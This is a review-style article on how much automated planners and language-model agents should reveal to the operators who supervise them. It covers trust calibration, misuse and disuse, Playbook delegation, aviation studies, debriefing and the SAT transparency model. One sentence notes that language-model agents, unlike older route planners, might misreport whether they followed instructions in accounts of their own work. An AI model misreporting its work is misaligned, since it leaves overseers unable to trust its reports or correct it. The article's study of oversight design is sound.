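# Transparency in delegation interfaces and operator trust in autonomous teammates

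## Why an operator needs to see what an automated planner is doing

A delegation interface is the display and controls a person uses to give a goal to an automated planner and oversee how the planner pursues it. These interfaces exist for unmanned vehicles, flight planning and industrial process control, and more recently for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as editing software or operating a computer. Most of the research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and much of it is military. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments on how much an automated system should reveal about its own workings, nine of which had a military setting.

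Suppose an operator is defending a base with drones, ground robots and patrol boats. A sensor picks up an unidentified vessel heading for the fuel pier, and the operator asks the planner for a way to identify it while keeping the perimeter covered. The planner recommends sending a patrol boat, which would arrive in nine minutes, and lists a drone that could arrive in four as the alternative. The screen shows the two routes on a map with a button under each. The planner may have ranked the slower plan first because the drone lacks the fuel to stay over the target, or because the planner is using a wind forecast that went out of date an hour ago. The screen looks the same in either case, so the operator has to choose a plan without knowing which reason applies.

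The details are invented, but experimenters have used much the same arrangement. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) gave participants a base-defence task in which a simulated agent managed a mixed team of vehicles. The agent in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* offered a top and a secondary recommendation for every mission.

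Here, as in the literature, the operator is the person who delegates a task to an automated system and answers for the result. The planner is the software that turns a goal and constraints into a sequence of actions, whether it is a classical search algorithm or a language-model agent. Researchers call a system an autonomous teammate when it pursues a shared goal for stretches without step-by-step commands. For example, an operator might approve sending a patrol boat to intercept a vessel, and the boat then finds its own way there. The operator is still responsible for the outcome and has to explain why if the vessel reaches the pier.

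### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An operator who accepts a planner's proposal may trust the planner or may have run out of time. Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the operator's attitude that the planner will help achieve the goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Reliance is accepting what the planner proposes or leaving it unchecked.

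The definition of trust that Lee and See found to be the most widely used, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See argue against this definition using Ajzen and Fishbein's account, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Other factors, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill, intervene along the way. An operator can trust a planner and still do the job by hand because setting up the automation takes more effort than it saves. A high acceptance rate is therefore not enough to show that operators trust a planner, and they may not use it even if they report high trust in a questionnaire.

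Trustworthiness is how capable the planner really is at the task in hand, whatever anyone thinks of it. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the planner is in the situation at hand. Lee and See add two refinements that are important for planners, resolution and specificity, which a single score for "trust in the system" does not capture. Trust has poor resolution if the operator's confidence barely changes when a planner goes from excellent to nearly useless, even if that trust is right on average. Trust is specific if it attaches to particular functions and moments. An operator with highly specific trust might accept the planner's routes for ground robots, doubt its fuel estimates for drones, and doubt everything it proposes in fog.

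Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, put the idea into symbols. Let $P_{auto}$ be the probability that the automated system succeeds at a task and $P_{trust}$ the user's estimate of that probability. Trust is calibrated when the two are equal, and the user over-trusts when $P_{trust} > P_{auto}$. Since nobody can read $P_{trust}$ directly, they bring in the probability $P_{man}$ that the user would succeed by hand, and the user's own estimate of it, $\hat{P}_{man}$. Their working test for over-trust is then

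$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} > P_{auto}.$$

They infer the first inequality from the user's choice to hand the task over, and the second means that the user would have done better alone. The test is practical, but it ignores the distinction that Lee and See insist on, because it treats a user who delegates out of tiredness the same as one who delegates out of misplaced confidence. The test also shows why a mediocre planner can be worth relying on. Someone who cannot steer a dozen vehicles by hand has a $P_{man}$ close to zero, so accepting a planner that is right six times in ten may be sensible.

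### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave two errors in relying on automation their standard names. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

The standard example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Lee and See report that its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of installing them.

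Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the condition being detected is. In a hypothetical case, a fault occurs on one mission in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one per cent of healthy missions. A thousand missions then produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will probably miss the real fault.

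In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) describe roughly the following possible outcomes when a planner proposes and an operator decides.

| The planner's proposal | What the operator does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Sound | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Faulty | Accepts it | Misuse |
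| Faulty | Overrides it and corrects the fault | Proper disuse |
| Faulty | Overrides it with another bad plan | Error |

Over-reliance, as the term is used here, is the third row, where the operator accepts a planner's output that is wrong and should have been rejected or checked. It comes in two forms. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, as seems to have happened on the *Royal Majesty*. In an error of commission, the operator follows the automation despite other evidence that it is wrong, for example by accepting the planner's wind forecast when the base's own weather station contradicts it on the next screen. Discussions of trust tend to omit the last row. Recognizing a bad plan is not enough, because an operator who rejects it without understanding what is wrong with it may well replace it with a worse one.

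Simply making a planner more persuasive will reduce disuse but increase misuse. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who can see that a planner is unreliable should trust it less. A good interface should lead operators to accept sound plans more often and faulty ones less often. Measuring only how much people trust or accept a planner therefore does not distinguish a good interface from a merely convincing one.

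### What trust can rest on

If trust is to follow the planner's real capability, the operator needs information about that capability. Lee and See sort it into three kinds.

Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it operates, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals in it. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it within the range they intended. Chen and colleagues illustrate all three with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. To understand its process, the operator should know whether the algorithm only monitors an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance. To understand its performance, the operator should know that the vehicle tends to be unreliable on some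 kinds of terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer.

In the base example, a track record is the easiest of these to collect but the weakest guide to choosing between the two plans. The planner may have been right on 95 of its last 100 missions, but the operator can't tell from that average whether it is right this time. Knowing the planner's process can sometimes help with this. An operator who learns that the ranking depends on wind, and that the forecast is old, has a reason to doubt this particular plan. Knowing the planner's purpose helps when it is used for a task it wasn't designed for. If it was built for surveillance and not interception, its good record at surveillance is little evidence that it will plan an interception well.

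People can also guess how a system works by watching it perform, and use an understanding of how it works to predict its performance in untried conditions. Lee and See report that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be robust, while trust based on only one is volatile. They suggest that this is why trust in automation appears robust in some studies and fragile in others. Robust trust is an advantage only if it is also correct. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe accounts in which trust in automation begins with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do.

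Lee and See warn that merely making information available will not ensure appropriate trust, because people form trust partly by analysis, partly by analogy with things they already know, and to a large extent by feeling.

### Seeing through a system and seeing into it

The usual name for what such a display provides is "transparency", but the literature uses that word in two opposite senses, which Van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In the first sense, a system is transparent when the user does not notice it. A surgeon or bomb-disposal technician working through a remote-controlled robot wants a fast link and good feedback, so that handling the distant object feels like handling it directly. In the second sense, a transparent system is conspicuous, because its interface shows what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues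 note that "apparent" might be the better word.

Transparency here means that the operator can see the planner's reasoning. If the planner were transparent in the sense of being invisible, the operator could not usefully supervise it, because they would see a patrol boat moving but not the reasoning that sent it.

There is a smaller disagreement within the second sense. Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface enables an operator to understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. A report from Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, cites the same work but defines transparency as the operator's awareness of those things. The interface definition is more useful because it leaves open whether a given display makes a busy operator aware, which experiments can test. Under the DST Group's definition, a display that leaves the operator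 ignorant cannot be called transparent at all.

Human factors researchers call this awareness situation awareness. Endsley (1995), whose account Chen and colleagues adopt, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The operator at the base perceives a vessel on the radar, understands that it is closing on the fuel, and anticipates its arrival in about ten minutes. An operator who delegates must also keep track of the agent. Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016) stress in *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* that operators need to be aware of the agent's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes as well as their surroundings. The SAT model, which sorts what a planner's display should contain, grew out of the parallel between these two kinds of awareness.

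### The automation conundrum

Much of a planner's appeal is that the operator can look away from the screen, but this creates a problem that gets worse as the planner improves. The engineer Mica Endsley called it the automation conundrum in 2017. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. "More automation" covers more functions, longer periods, higher levels of authority and longer sequences of tasks, and delegating to a planner generally involves all of these.

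The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American expert committee, explains why people lose awareness of what an automated system is doing. People are poor at watching for rare events, and growing trust gives them less reason to watch. Many automated systems also give little feedback about their own state. Someone who no longer performs a task is less engaged with it, and so takes in less even when looking. Competing work, which is usually the reason for automating, makes the loss worse. The committee expects the largest loss where a system completes an entire function, from gathering data to acting on it. Keeping the human involved at an intermediate level of automation improves awareness but, in the committee's reading, generally not by enough to make up the loss.

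The conundrum is that a more reliable planner can leave its operator less likely to catch a failure when one occurs. This does not imply that reliable systems do worse overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a planner fails on 10 per cent of missions and its operator catches 80 per cent of the failures, so that 2 per cent of missions end in an uncorrected failure. If the planner improves until it fails on only 1 per cent of missions, but the operator becomes so inattentive that they catch only 30 per cent of the failures, uncorrected failures fall to 0.7 per cent of missions. The second arrangement has fewer uncorrected failures, but its operator is a weak safeguard against the failures that remain. If those are the unusual and serious ones, the number of failures is the wrong measure. Onnasch and colleagues described a related pattern in 2014, the "lumberjack effect", in which more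 automation improves results while all is well, but the dependence it creates can make matters worse when something fails.

Transparency is attractive because it could relieve some of the conundrum while keeping the benefits of automation, which is why Van de Merwe and colleagues describe it as a potential "free lunch". Chen and colleagues, however, expect extra information to add to the operator's workload unless designers integrate it well. The National Academies committee also points out that greater transparency helps only once the operator is paying attention to the system. Operators are already doing so when they choose between two plans, but they may not be twenty minutes into the mission.

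Okamura and Yamada found a small example of the second problem. Participants in their online experiment inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, choosing at each checkpoint whether to use its automatic inspection or check the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in bad, while the experimenters designed the pictures so that people would judge more than 75 per cent correctly by eye. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the automatic system's current reliability. Participants who had only this indicator kept over-trusting the drone when the weather turned bad, but brief warning cues shown only after the software detected over-reliance did change people's choices.

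That result comes from one simple task, and the indicator gave a reliability level without reasons, so richer displays might do better. It does show that an accurate display can have no effect even when operators can easily see it. Designers of delegation interfaces therefore need to know whether showing operators the planner's working restores enough awareness for them to catch its rare failures.

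## How operators hand tasks to a planner before, during and after a mission

People understand much of a subordinate's behaviour because they gave the instructions. An operator who has told a drone to search the harbour and come home, for example, does not need a display to explain why the drone is over the harbour. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman apply this kind of delegation to machines. The operator says what they want in as much or as little detail as they choose, and the planner works out the rest and reports back.

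In what Miller and Parasuraman call "adaptable" automation, the operator decides when the machine takes over a task or hands it back. They contrast this with static automation, where designers fix the machine's tasks in advance, and adaptive automation, where the software decides when to take over or hand back a task and can surprise the person supervising it. In an earlier paper, *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002), Miller, Funk and colleagues attribute most of the expected benefits to the operator staying involved in creating, reviewing and monitoring the plan. If they are right, that involvement would ease the automation conundrum.

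### What the operator can specify

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds of instruction and the duty each places on the subordinate. The examples in the table are invented and use the scenario of the base with the unidentified vessel.

| Instruction | Example | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Identify the vessel | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
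| Plan | Send the patrol boat up the north channel, then hold beside the vessel | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Negative constraint | Keep drones away from the town | Avoid that state or action, or report that it can't |
| Stipulation | Leave one ground robot at the gate | Include that state or action, or report that it can't |
| Policy | Fast identification is good, and low fuel is bad | Choose the options that score best under those priorities |

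An operator can combine these, for example by giving a goal with two constraints. The choice between a goal and a plan affects how much the operator will need to see later. If the operator specifies every step, the planner's actions should rarely be surprising, but the operator is responsible for whether the steps work. If the operator gives a goal instead, the planner chooses how to reach it. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, point out that telling a robot what to do but not how to do it can lead to behaviour its human partner did not expect.

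A policy suits cases where the operator cannot foresee the situation well enough to name a goal or a plan. Miller describes it as a set of rules, each with a value for how good or bad it is when the rule holds. The total for a situation $s$ can be written as

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(s),$$

where $r_i(s)$ is 1 if rule $i$ holds in that situation and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the value the operator has given the rule. Suppose that identifying the vessel within five minutes is worth +5 and letting a vehicle fall below its fuel reserve is worth −6. The drone arrives in four minutes but breaches its reserve, so it scores −1. The patrol boat takes nine minutes and breaches nothing, so it scores 0 and ranks first. An operator who can see which rules applied knows that fuel decided the ranking, and knows to check the wind forecast behind the fuel estimate. Miller's group built a policy system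 of this kind to share out communications bandwidth on a battlefield according to a commander's priorities.

The operator also decides how much authority to give the planner. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) separates this from how abstract the task is and how many resources the planner may use. A planner with full authority acts without reporting anything. One with less authority may have to report what it did, give the operator a chance to override it, or wait for approval. One with even less can only recommend plans or comment on the operator's.

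A subordinate's authority can vary within one mission. For a task called "Overfly target", Miller suggests that a subordinate might need approval to get an aircraft airborne, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to photograph it. *Designing by Degree* applies a similar idea to an uncrewed naval vessel. It compares task delegation and goal delegation with a pattern that mixes levels across the stages of a decision.

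These settings affect when a display is useful. If the planner needs approval, the operator has to see the plan before anything moves. If the operator can only override the planner, they have to notice a problem in time to act. Miller warns that this may not be possible and that a late intervention can itself destabilize the system.

### One call to a Playbook

Miller's group modeled its delegation systems on a sports team's playbook and called the result Playbook. A play is a named, adjustable task template that the operator and planner both know. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" from American football, in which players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name identifies the goal and excludes some ways of reaching it, such as running with the ball. The players still have many choices about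 who runs where and when to throw.

The prototype that Miller describes in most detail, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, planned missions for teams of unmanned combat aircraft. The operator first chose from three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. If the operator chooses Airfield Denial, which means preventing the enemy from using an airfield, the shared task model already specifies an ingress phase (flying in), an attack and an egress phase (flying out). This model is a structured description of tasks that both the operator and the planner can refer to. The play may also include a task to suppress air defences.

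In addition to the play name, the operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by clicking on a map. These are stipulations, so any plan the software produces has to include them. The operator can choose the aircraft or leave that to the planner.

At this point the operator can press "Finish Plan" and hand over everything else, or specify the task in more detail. Opening the ingress phase brings up a template with a take-off followed by one or more flights to a location. The operator can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed. The menus list only currently feasible options. The operator can continue down to the simplest behaviours the aircraft's control software can execute, or stop at any level.

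When the operator hands over the partial plan, the planner checks whether the plan can be completed within the constraints. If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, for example, the planner reports that it cannot find a workable plan. The operator might then choose a closer staging point or different aircraft and try again. If the plan is feasible, the planner fills in the missing tasks. The operator can inspect the tasks in the upper half of the screen and call up a timeline of what each aircraft will do.

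The operator can change the tasks and constraints directly on that screen. For example, if the planner has chosen to fly in formation and the operator would prefer the aircraft to spread out, the operator can change that choice and ask the planner to complete the plan again, without redrawing every route.

In the full design, the accepted plan goes to a separate component that makes small adjustments during the flight and passes commands to the control algorithms. The planner would monitor for headwinds, equipment failures or enemy action that made the mission unlikely to succeed, and report them. The prototype did not include these in-flight functions because its developers intended it for planning on the ground before a mission. It also supported only plans and stipulations, although Miller expected that adding goals and negative constraints would need fairly modest changes. It could produce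 a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections by the operator.

### Why a shared vocabulary helps

An operator given only a list of coordinates and times may not know what each movement is for, even if the list describes the mission exactly. If the planner labels the same movements "Ingress" and "Defense Suppression", the operator can tell where each one fits. Miller and Parasuraman argue that delegation requires a shared hierarchical task model partly for this reason. The model lets the supervisor assign work at different levels.

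Miller and colleagues compare the model to a briefing. When a commander announces a ground attack mission, trained pilots already know roughly what they will be doing and which decisions remain open. In this example, a ground attack must contain an ingress, an attack on the target and an egress. Suppressing the enemy's defences is optional and can be done with artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. If a planner labels part of its plan "Defense Suppression: decoy", the operator can therefore see what the movement is meant to achieve and which alternatives were not chosen, even without a written explanation on the display.

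The same hierarchy helps designers decide how much detail to show. Miller and colleagues distinguish the lowest level at which a person would want to give instructions from the lowest level at which the software must reason. An operator might want to send an aircraft to a position without choosing its speed and attitude on the way. The software still has to calculate those settings, but the operator does not normally need to see them.

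A shared instruction also gives the operator a standard for judging the planner. Miller notes that a supervisor can check whether a subordinate acted within the instructions and, if not, ask whether the subordinate received them, understood the terms and was capable of the task. For example, misunderstanding "near the pier" is a different failure from having a boat that is too slow. Separating such failures fits Lee and See's argument that trust should attach to particular functions.

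However, a familiar label can make the operator wrongly confident that the planner has been built with the same assumptions. A football captain doesn't need to tell players not to shoot their opponents, because the players already know the rules of the game and of society. Miller calls these unstated rules and priorities a "backplane". A human pilot might ask for confirmation before carrying out a plan that would leave no fuel to get home, but a planner will raise the problem only if its designers have built in that check. Miller recommends that plays flag such conflicts before execution.

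He also treats delegation to machines as simpler in one respect, because machines had "to date at least" never tried to mislead their supervisors about whether they were following instructions. That assumption was reasonable for route planners in 2014, but it is a weaker basis for trusting language-model agents that write accounts of their own work.

### Delegation in aviation

Some of the most developed tests of these ideas come from research on flying airliners with one pilot instead of two. The second pilot shares the workload and checks the first pilot's work, so researchers have looked for ways for automation and ground staff to do the same.

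In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe how research at NASA led to three principles for working with automation. In the first experiment, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and from separate stations. When separated, the pilots were less certain who was flying and whether the other pilot had entered a new altitude. Pilots sitting together can see many of these things without being told. NASA later added displays of each person's responsibilities, and crews with these displays shared more information relevant to their decisions.

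The group then gave staff on the ground a planner that ranked airports for aircraft that needed to divert. Participants found it useful but did not always know which factors it prioritized. One could not tell whether it was weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. This could be disuse caused by a lack of transparency, although the participant may have been right to be cautious.

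NASA's principles came from the training that airlines give crews in working together:

- Two-way communication means that the operator and automation can exchange information about goals, confidence and reasons in a language they share.
- Transparency means that the operator can understand what the automation is doing and why.
- Operator-directed control means that the person decides how to divide the work and remains responsible for the final decision. The automation can still act by itself within a task that the operator has delegated.

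Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, built these principles into a ground station with 13 plays. If a passenger becomes critically ill, the operator calls the Medical Emergency play, which gives extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. In the paper's example, the planner recommends Cheyenne, which has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the runway.

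A table shows these factors for each airport, with their weights above it. If the operator thinks landing quickly matters more than being near a trauma centre, they can change the weights and run the search again. The operator can then see why Cheyenne came first and whether a different judgement about the emergency would change the answer. A checklist shows which remaining tasks belong to the operator and which to the automation.

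Four dispatchers and two pilots tried the station with and without these features, in two 50-minute scenarios with up to 30 aircraft. All six preferred the version with the features. They were more confident that the diversions they chose were appropriate, averaging 7.83 out of 9 with the features and 6.33 without. Few of the other differences were statistically significant, and their ratings of whether the planner's recommendations were acceptable did not differ significantly.

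Six people are too few to conclude much from, and their confidence in a diversion doesn't show that it was the right one. The comparison is also of little use for judging plays, because participants called plays and could see some of the planner's reasons in both conditions. The full version added the weights, the table and the electronic checklist at once, so any one of them could have produced the preference.

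Twelve airline pilots used a later version, on a tablet-style device in a flight simulator, to make diversion decisions. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots found the decisions easier and their workload lower. They also claim that the features produce calibrated trust, increasing trust when it is appropriate and reducing it when it is not. Most of their data are ratings and comments, which are weak evidence for this claim. Showing calibration would require cases where the planner was wrong and a record of what the pilots then did.

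Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa tested the Playbook approach more directly in 2021. They designed an interface that let a single pilot call and modify plays together with an autonomous teammate that shared responsibility, authority and tasks. In an evaluation focused on dividing up work in real time, twenty pilots preferred the Playbook interface for collaborating with the teammate. In interviews, they stressed that human-like communication was critical for making decisions.

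The researchers group the skills such a teammate needs into communication, coordination, cooperation and cognition. The study provides good evidence that pilots find plays a natural way to work with automation, and its sample is larger than the NASA ground-station study's. But preferences and interviews don't establish whether the pilots would have rejected a bad plan more often.

### The cost of explanations during a mission

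Adding explanations to a screen may not help the operator, because it gives them more to read. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that the usual goal of transparency makes no sense if taken literally, because people cannot follow everything the automation does, and why, if it is also supposed to save them mental work.

Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds to plan a route by hand and 10 seconds to quickly approve a planner's route. Spending another 40 seconds reading the planner's reasons would reduce the time saved from 50 seconds to 10. With one vehicle, this may be a good use of time. If eight vehicles needed new routes at once, the operator would spend more than five minutes reading and have less attention for everything else happening at the base.

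The problem is worst when the operator is busiest, which is often when the planner is most useful. In some missions the explanation can't arrive because an enemy is jamming communications or a spacecraft is too far away for a timely exchange. Miller also complains that research on transparent displays had rarely examined workload when operators were overloaded and short of time, and that the studies that did measure workload often used coarse questionnaires.

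The objection is strongest against displays that explain everything. A short reason can save time if it spares the operator from investigating a plan, and an operator choosing between two plans has to give them some attention anyway. Miller would keep transparency, but he argues that the act of delegation should determine what the planner communicates. An operator who has already agreed to a route mainly needs to know when the vehicle cannot follow it.

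He compares this to an anaesthesiologist who supervises several junior colleagues at once. The supervisor reviews their initial plans and then hears occasional updates, but the junior colleagues can interrupt if something significant departs from the plan. The warning cues that worked in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment were also interruptions, but they were triggered by the operator's over-reliance rather than by a deviation from a plan.

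### Moving the information to planning and debriefing

If the operator is too busy to absorb an explanation during the mission, much of it can come before or after. Miller calls this "displaced transparency". Before the mission, the operator and planner can agree on goals, methods and what to do if conditions change. Afterwards, they can review what the planner did and why, so the operator knows what to expect next time.

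His example is a reconnaissance mission with the following agreed plan.

| Time from start | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0:00 to 1:00 | Ingress: fly to the search area |
| 1:00 to 2:00 | Search for a target |
| From 2:00, if the vehicle has found a target | Monitor it for an hour |
| From 2:00, if it has found nothing | Traverse to the exit point |

At minute 45, the supervisor has received no messages. Without looking at a screen, they can still estimate the vehicle's position and say that it should be on its way in to begin a search, which should start in 15 minutes. This covers the current activity, the reason for it and what comes next, which are the three kinds of information in the SAT model.

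A supervisor who knows the plan can also learn more from a short message. If the vehicle reports a headwind that will reduce its ground speed by a quarter for the whole first leg, the supervisor can work out from the plan that the leg will take 80 minutes instead of 60 and that the search will begin 20 minutes late.

After two hours, the supervisor can infer from the single word "monitoring" that the vehicle has found a target, because that is the only agreed reason to monitor. A supervisor who missed the detection report will expect the vehicle to head for the exit, so they will ask why it is monitoring and learn the one fact they lacked, that it found a target. Even a fuel leak that ruins the plan is easier to discuss, because both sides know roughly where the vehicle is, how far it has to travel home and which task it will have to abandon.

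The supervisor's knowledge at minute 45 is a prediction, however, and Miller acknowledges that it can be wrong. A silent vehicle may be on schedule, or it may have crashed at minute 20. Occasional confirmations would help the supervisor tell the difference and would require little attention.

Errors that the planner cannot detect are harder to deal with. If it is using an out-of-date wind forecast, it may detect no deviation from the plan to report. A supervisor who had agreed to the plan using the same forecast would share the mistake. Advance planning reduces how much the planner has to explain, but the operator still needs an independent way to check where the vehicle is and what conditions it faces.

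Debriefing after a mission can correct the operator's expectations for later ones. In Miller's example, a supervisor learns in a debriefing that a teammate tends to favour finishing quickly. When the sensor gives an ambiguous signal on the next mission, the supervisor can predict that this teammate is more likely to leave than to stay and monitor, even if the supervisor disagrees with that preference.

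### What human teams can tell us about this

Miller supports the idea with 1999 work by Entin and Serfaty, which he cites as evidence that high-performing human teams often communicate less, and less explicitly, than less integrated teams. He attributes this to experienced teammates having similar mental models of the task, which let them leave most of it unsaid. This connects to model reconciliation, a theory in which an explanation needs to address only the differences between two parties' understanding.

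Good teams may be able to communicate briefly because they have trained together for a long time, so their example doesn't show that saying less makes a team better. A new operator paired with an unfamiliar planner lacks that history. If designers removed messages from the display without first building shared understanding, the operator would lose information that an expert team can do without.

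In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples totalling 2,136 participants, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent on average compared with control groups. The effect size was $d = 0.67$, meaning that the averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average debriefed participant would do better than about 75 per cent of the control group. The 25 per cent figure seems to describe this move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, rather than a quarter more work done or a quarter fewer errors.

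The effect is substantial, but both lines of evidence concern human teams. In a human debriefing, everyone can learn and change how they behave. A planner may do the same thing on the next mission unless someone changes its software, its settings or the play. The operator could still benefit from understanding the planner better, but that is only part of what a human team gains. Miller also notes that discussion can lead people to converge on a bad idea or to accept a dangerous practice as normal. An operator who hears a plausible explanation for the same fault after every mission might come to treat the fault as acceptable.

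Miller set out displaced transparency in 2018 and presented its application to machines as untested predictions. He expected that an operator whose understanding matched the planner's would need less time, effort and communication to reach the same situation awareness. He also expected planning to help operators infer what a teammate would do in situations they had not planned for, and debriefing to help them predict its behaviour on later missions.

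He proposed a simple experiment in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms. The experimenters could vary whether the person and robot agree about where the kits are, and whether the person knows how the robot chooses which kit to fetch. They could then give the person the same information before, during or after the task and compare how well the person anticipates the robot's behaviour.

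The closest evidence Miller cites that involves a machine is an analytic experiment in which a robot modelled what a human would do. The robot's decisions were 44 to 75 per cent better at avoiding conflicts over shared resources. This suggests that robots can benefit from understanding people, but it does not show that people supervise robots better after a briefing.

No one appears to have published a direct test of the full proposal since then. The pilot studies of plays cover a similar subject, but they were not designed to compare the same explanation given before, during and after a mission. A fair test would also have to count the time spent on planning and debriefing, because moving the reading out of the mission saves the operator's attention at a critical moment but may not reduce the total work. It would need to include some missions where the planner is wrong without detecting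 it, because a well-briefed operator might be most inclined to assume that all is well in those missions.

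## What a transparent plan display shows

If an operator has to judge a plan during a mission, the interface designer must decide which facts about the plan to show. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model for sorting those facts. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used the SAT model to design their displays, far more than used any other model.

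### The three levels of the SAT model

Level 1 covers the planner's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the planner's reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it accounted for. Level 3 covers the planner's predictions, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The levels match Endsley's levels of perception, understanding and anticipation, but they describe awareness of the planner instead of the surroundings. Chen and colleagues also drew on Lee's advice to show a system's purpose, process and performance, and on a way of building software agents around beliefs, desires and intentions.

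Endsley's levels describe a person's knowledge, and each builds on the one before it. An operator who hasn't noticed the vessel cannot understand what it is doing. The SAT levels describe information on a screen, and Chen and colleagues argue that an operator may not need all of it. Under time pressure, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough for an informed decision.

That shortcut depends on whether the display shows where its projection could be wrong. If the display predicts that the drone will run short of fuel but leaves out the reasoning, the operator won't know that the prediction depends on the wind. The operator would think to check it only if the display marked it as uncertain. Experimenters in the three research programmes that Chen's group later reviewed didn't test the shortcut directly. They added projections only to displays that already showed reasoning,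 so they never tried showing the proposed action and outcome alone.

### One plan on the screen

Chen and colleagues applied the levels to IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project to build an interface for one person to supervise many unmanned vehicles. Either the operator or the software can propose a play, and the software then works out a detailed plan. The encodings below apply their design proposals to the patrol boat that the planner recommends sending to the unidentified vessel.

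At level 1, the map shows the boat's proposed route. Another prototype interface, FLEX-IT, draws such routes as dashed lines that become solid when the operator confirms the plan. The IMPACT screen would also show the goal of the play and each vehicle's role and condition. A fuel gauge would show the remaining fuel against the tank's capacity, so the operator doesn't have to remember how much each vehicle can hold.

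Even this basic information can be more useful when the display shows it in more detail. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe an Army interface that drew only a connection between a robotic vehicle's starting point and its destination. An operator could not tell whether the vehicle would drive through a city's alleys or around the city. Their replacement drew the full path.

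At level 2, the operator needs to know why the planner chose a boat over a drone that could arrive five minutes sooner. Chen and colleagues borrow an encoding from Kilgore and Voshell in which a larger icon means a faster arrival and a more opaque icon means a better fit for the task. The drone would appear large but faded, and the boat small but solid. The operator can see at a glance that the drone is less suitable, but the icon doesn't show why.

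A second graphic can show the reason. It divides a vehicle's fuel into blocks, colours the blocks each planned task will use, and draws a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. Suppose the drone has ten blocks of fuel, has committed four to a patrol and must keep three in reserve. Flying to the vessel and staying over it would take five more, leaving only one, so the two blocks taken from the reserve would turn red.

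Level 2 in IMPACT also covers a vehicle that has lost contact. A red X marks where the link failed, with the time beside it. One dashed line leads to the original destination, and another leads to where the vehicle is instructed to go without a link. An operator supervising one of Miller's silent vehicles would know from this display that a fault had caused the silence, and where to look for the vehicle.

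At level 3, a timeline shows each vehicle in its own row, with longer bars for longer tasks. The display also shows the plan's chance of success and the limits of the information behind it. Chen and colleagues give an old weather report as an example of such a limit, and suggest a list that colours each source green, yellow or red by reliability. If the wind forecast is red, the operator has a reason to check the fuel calculation before accepting the slower boat.

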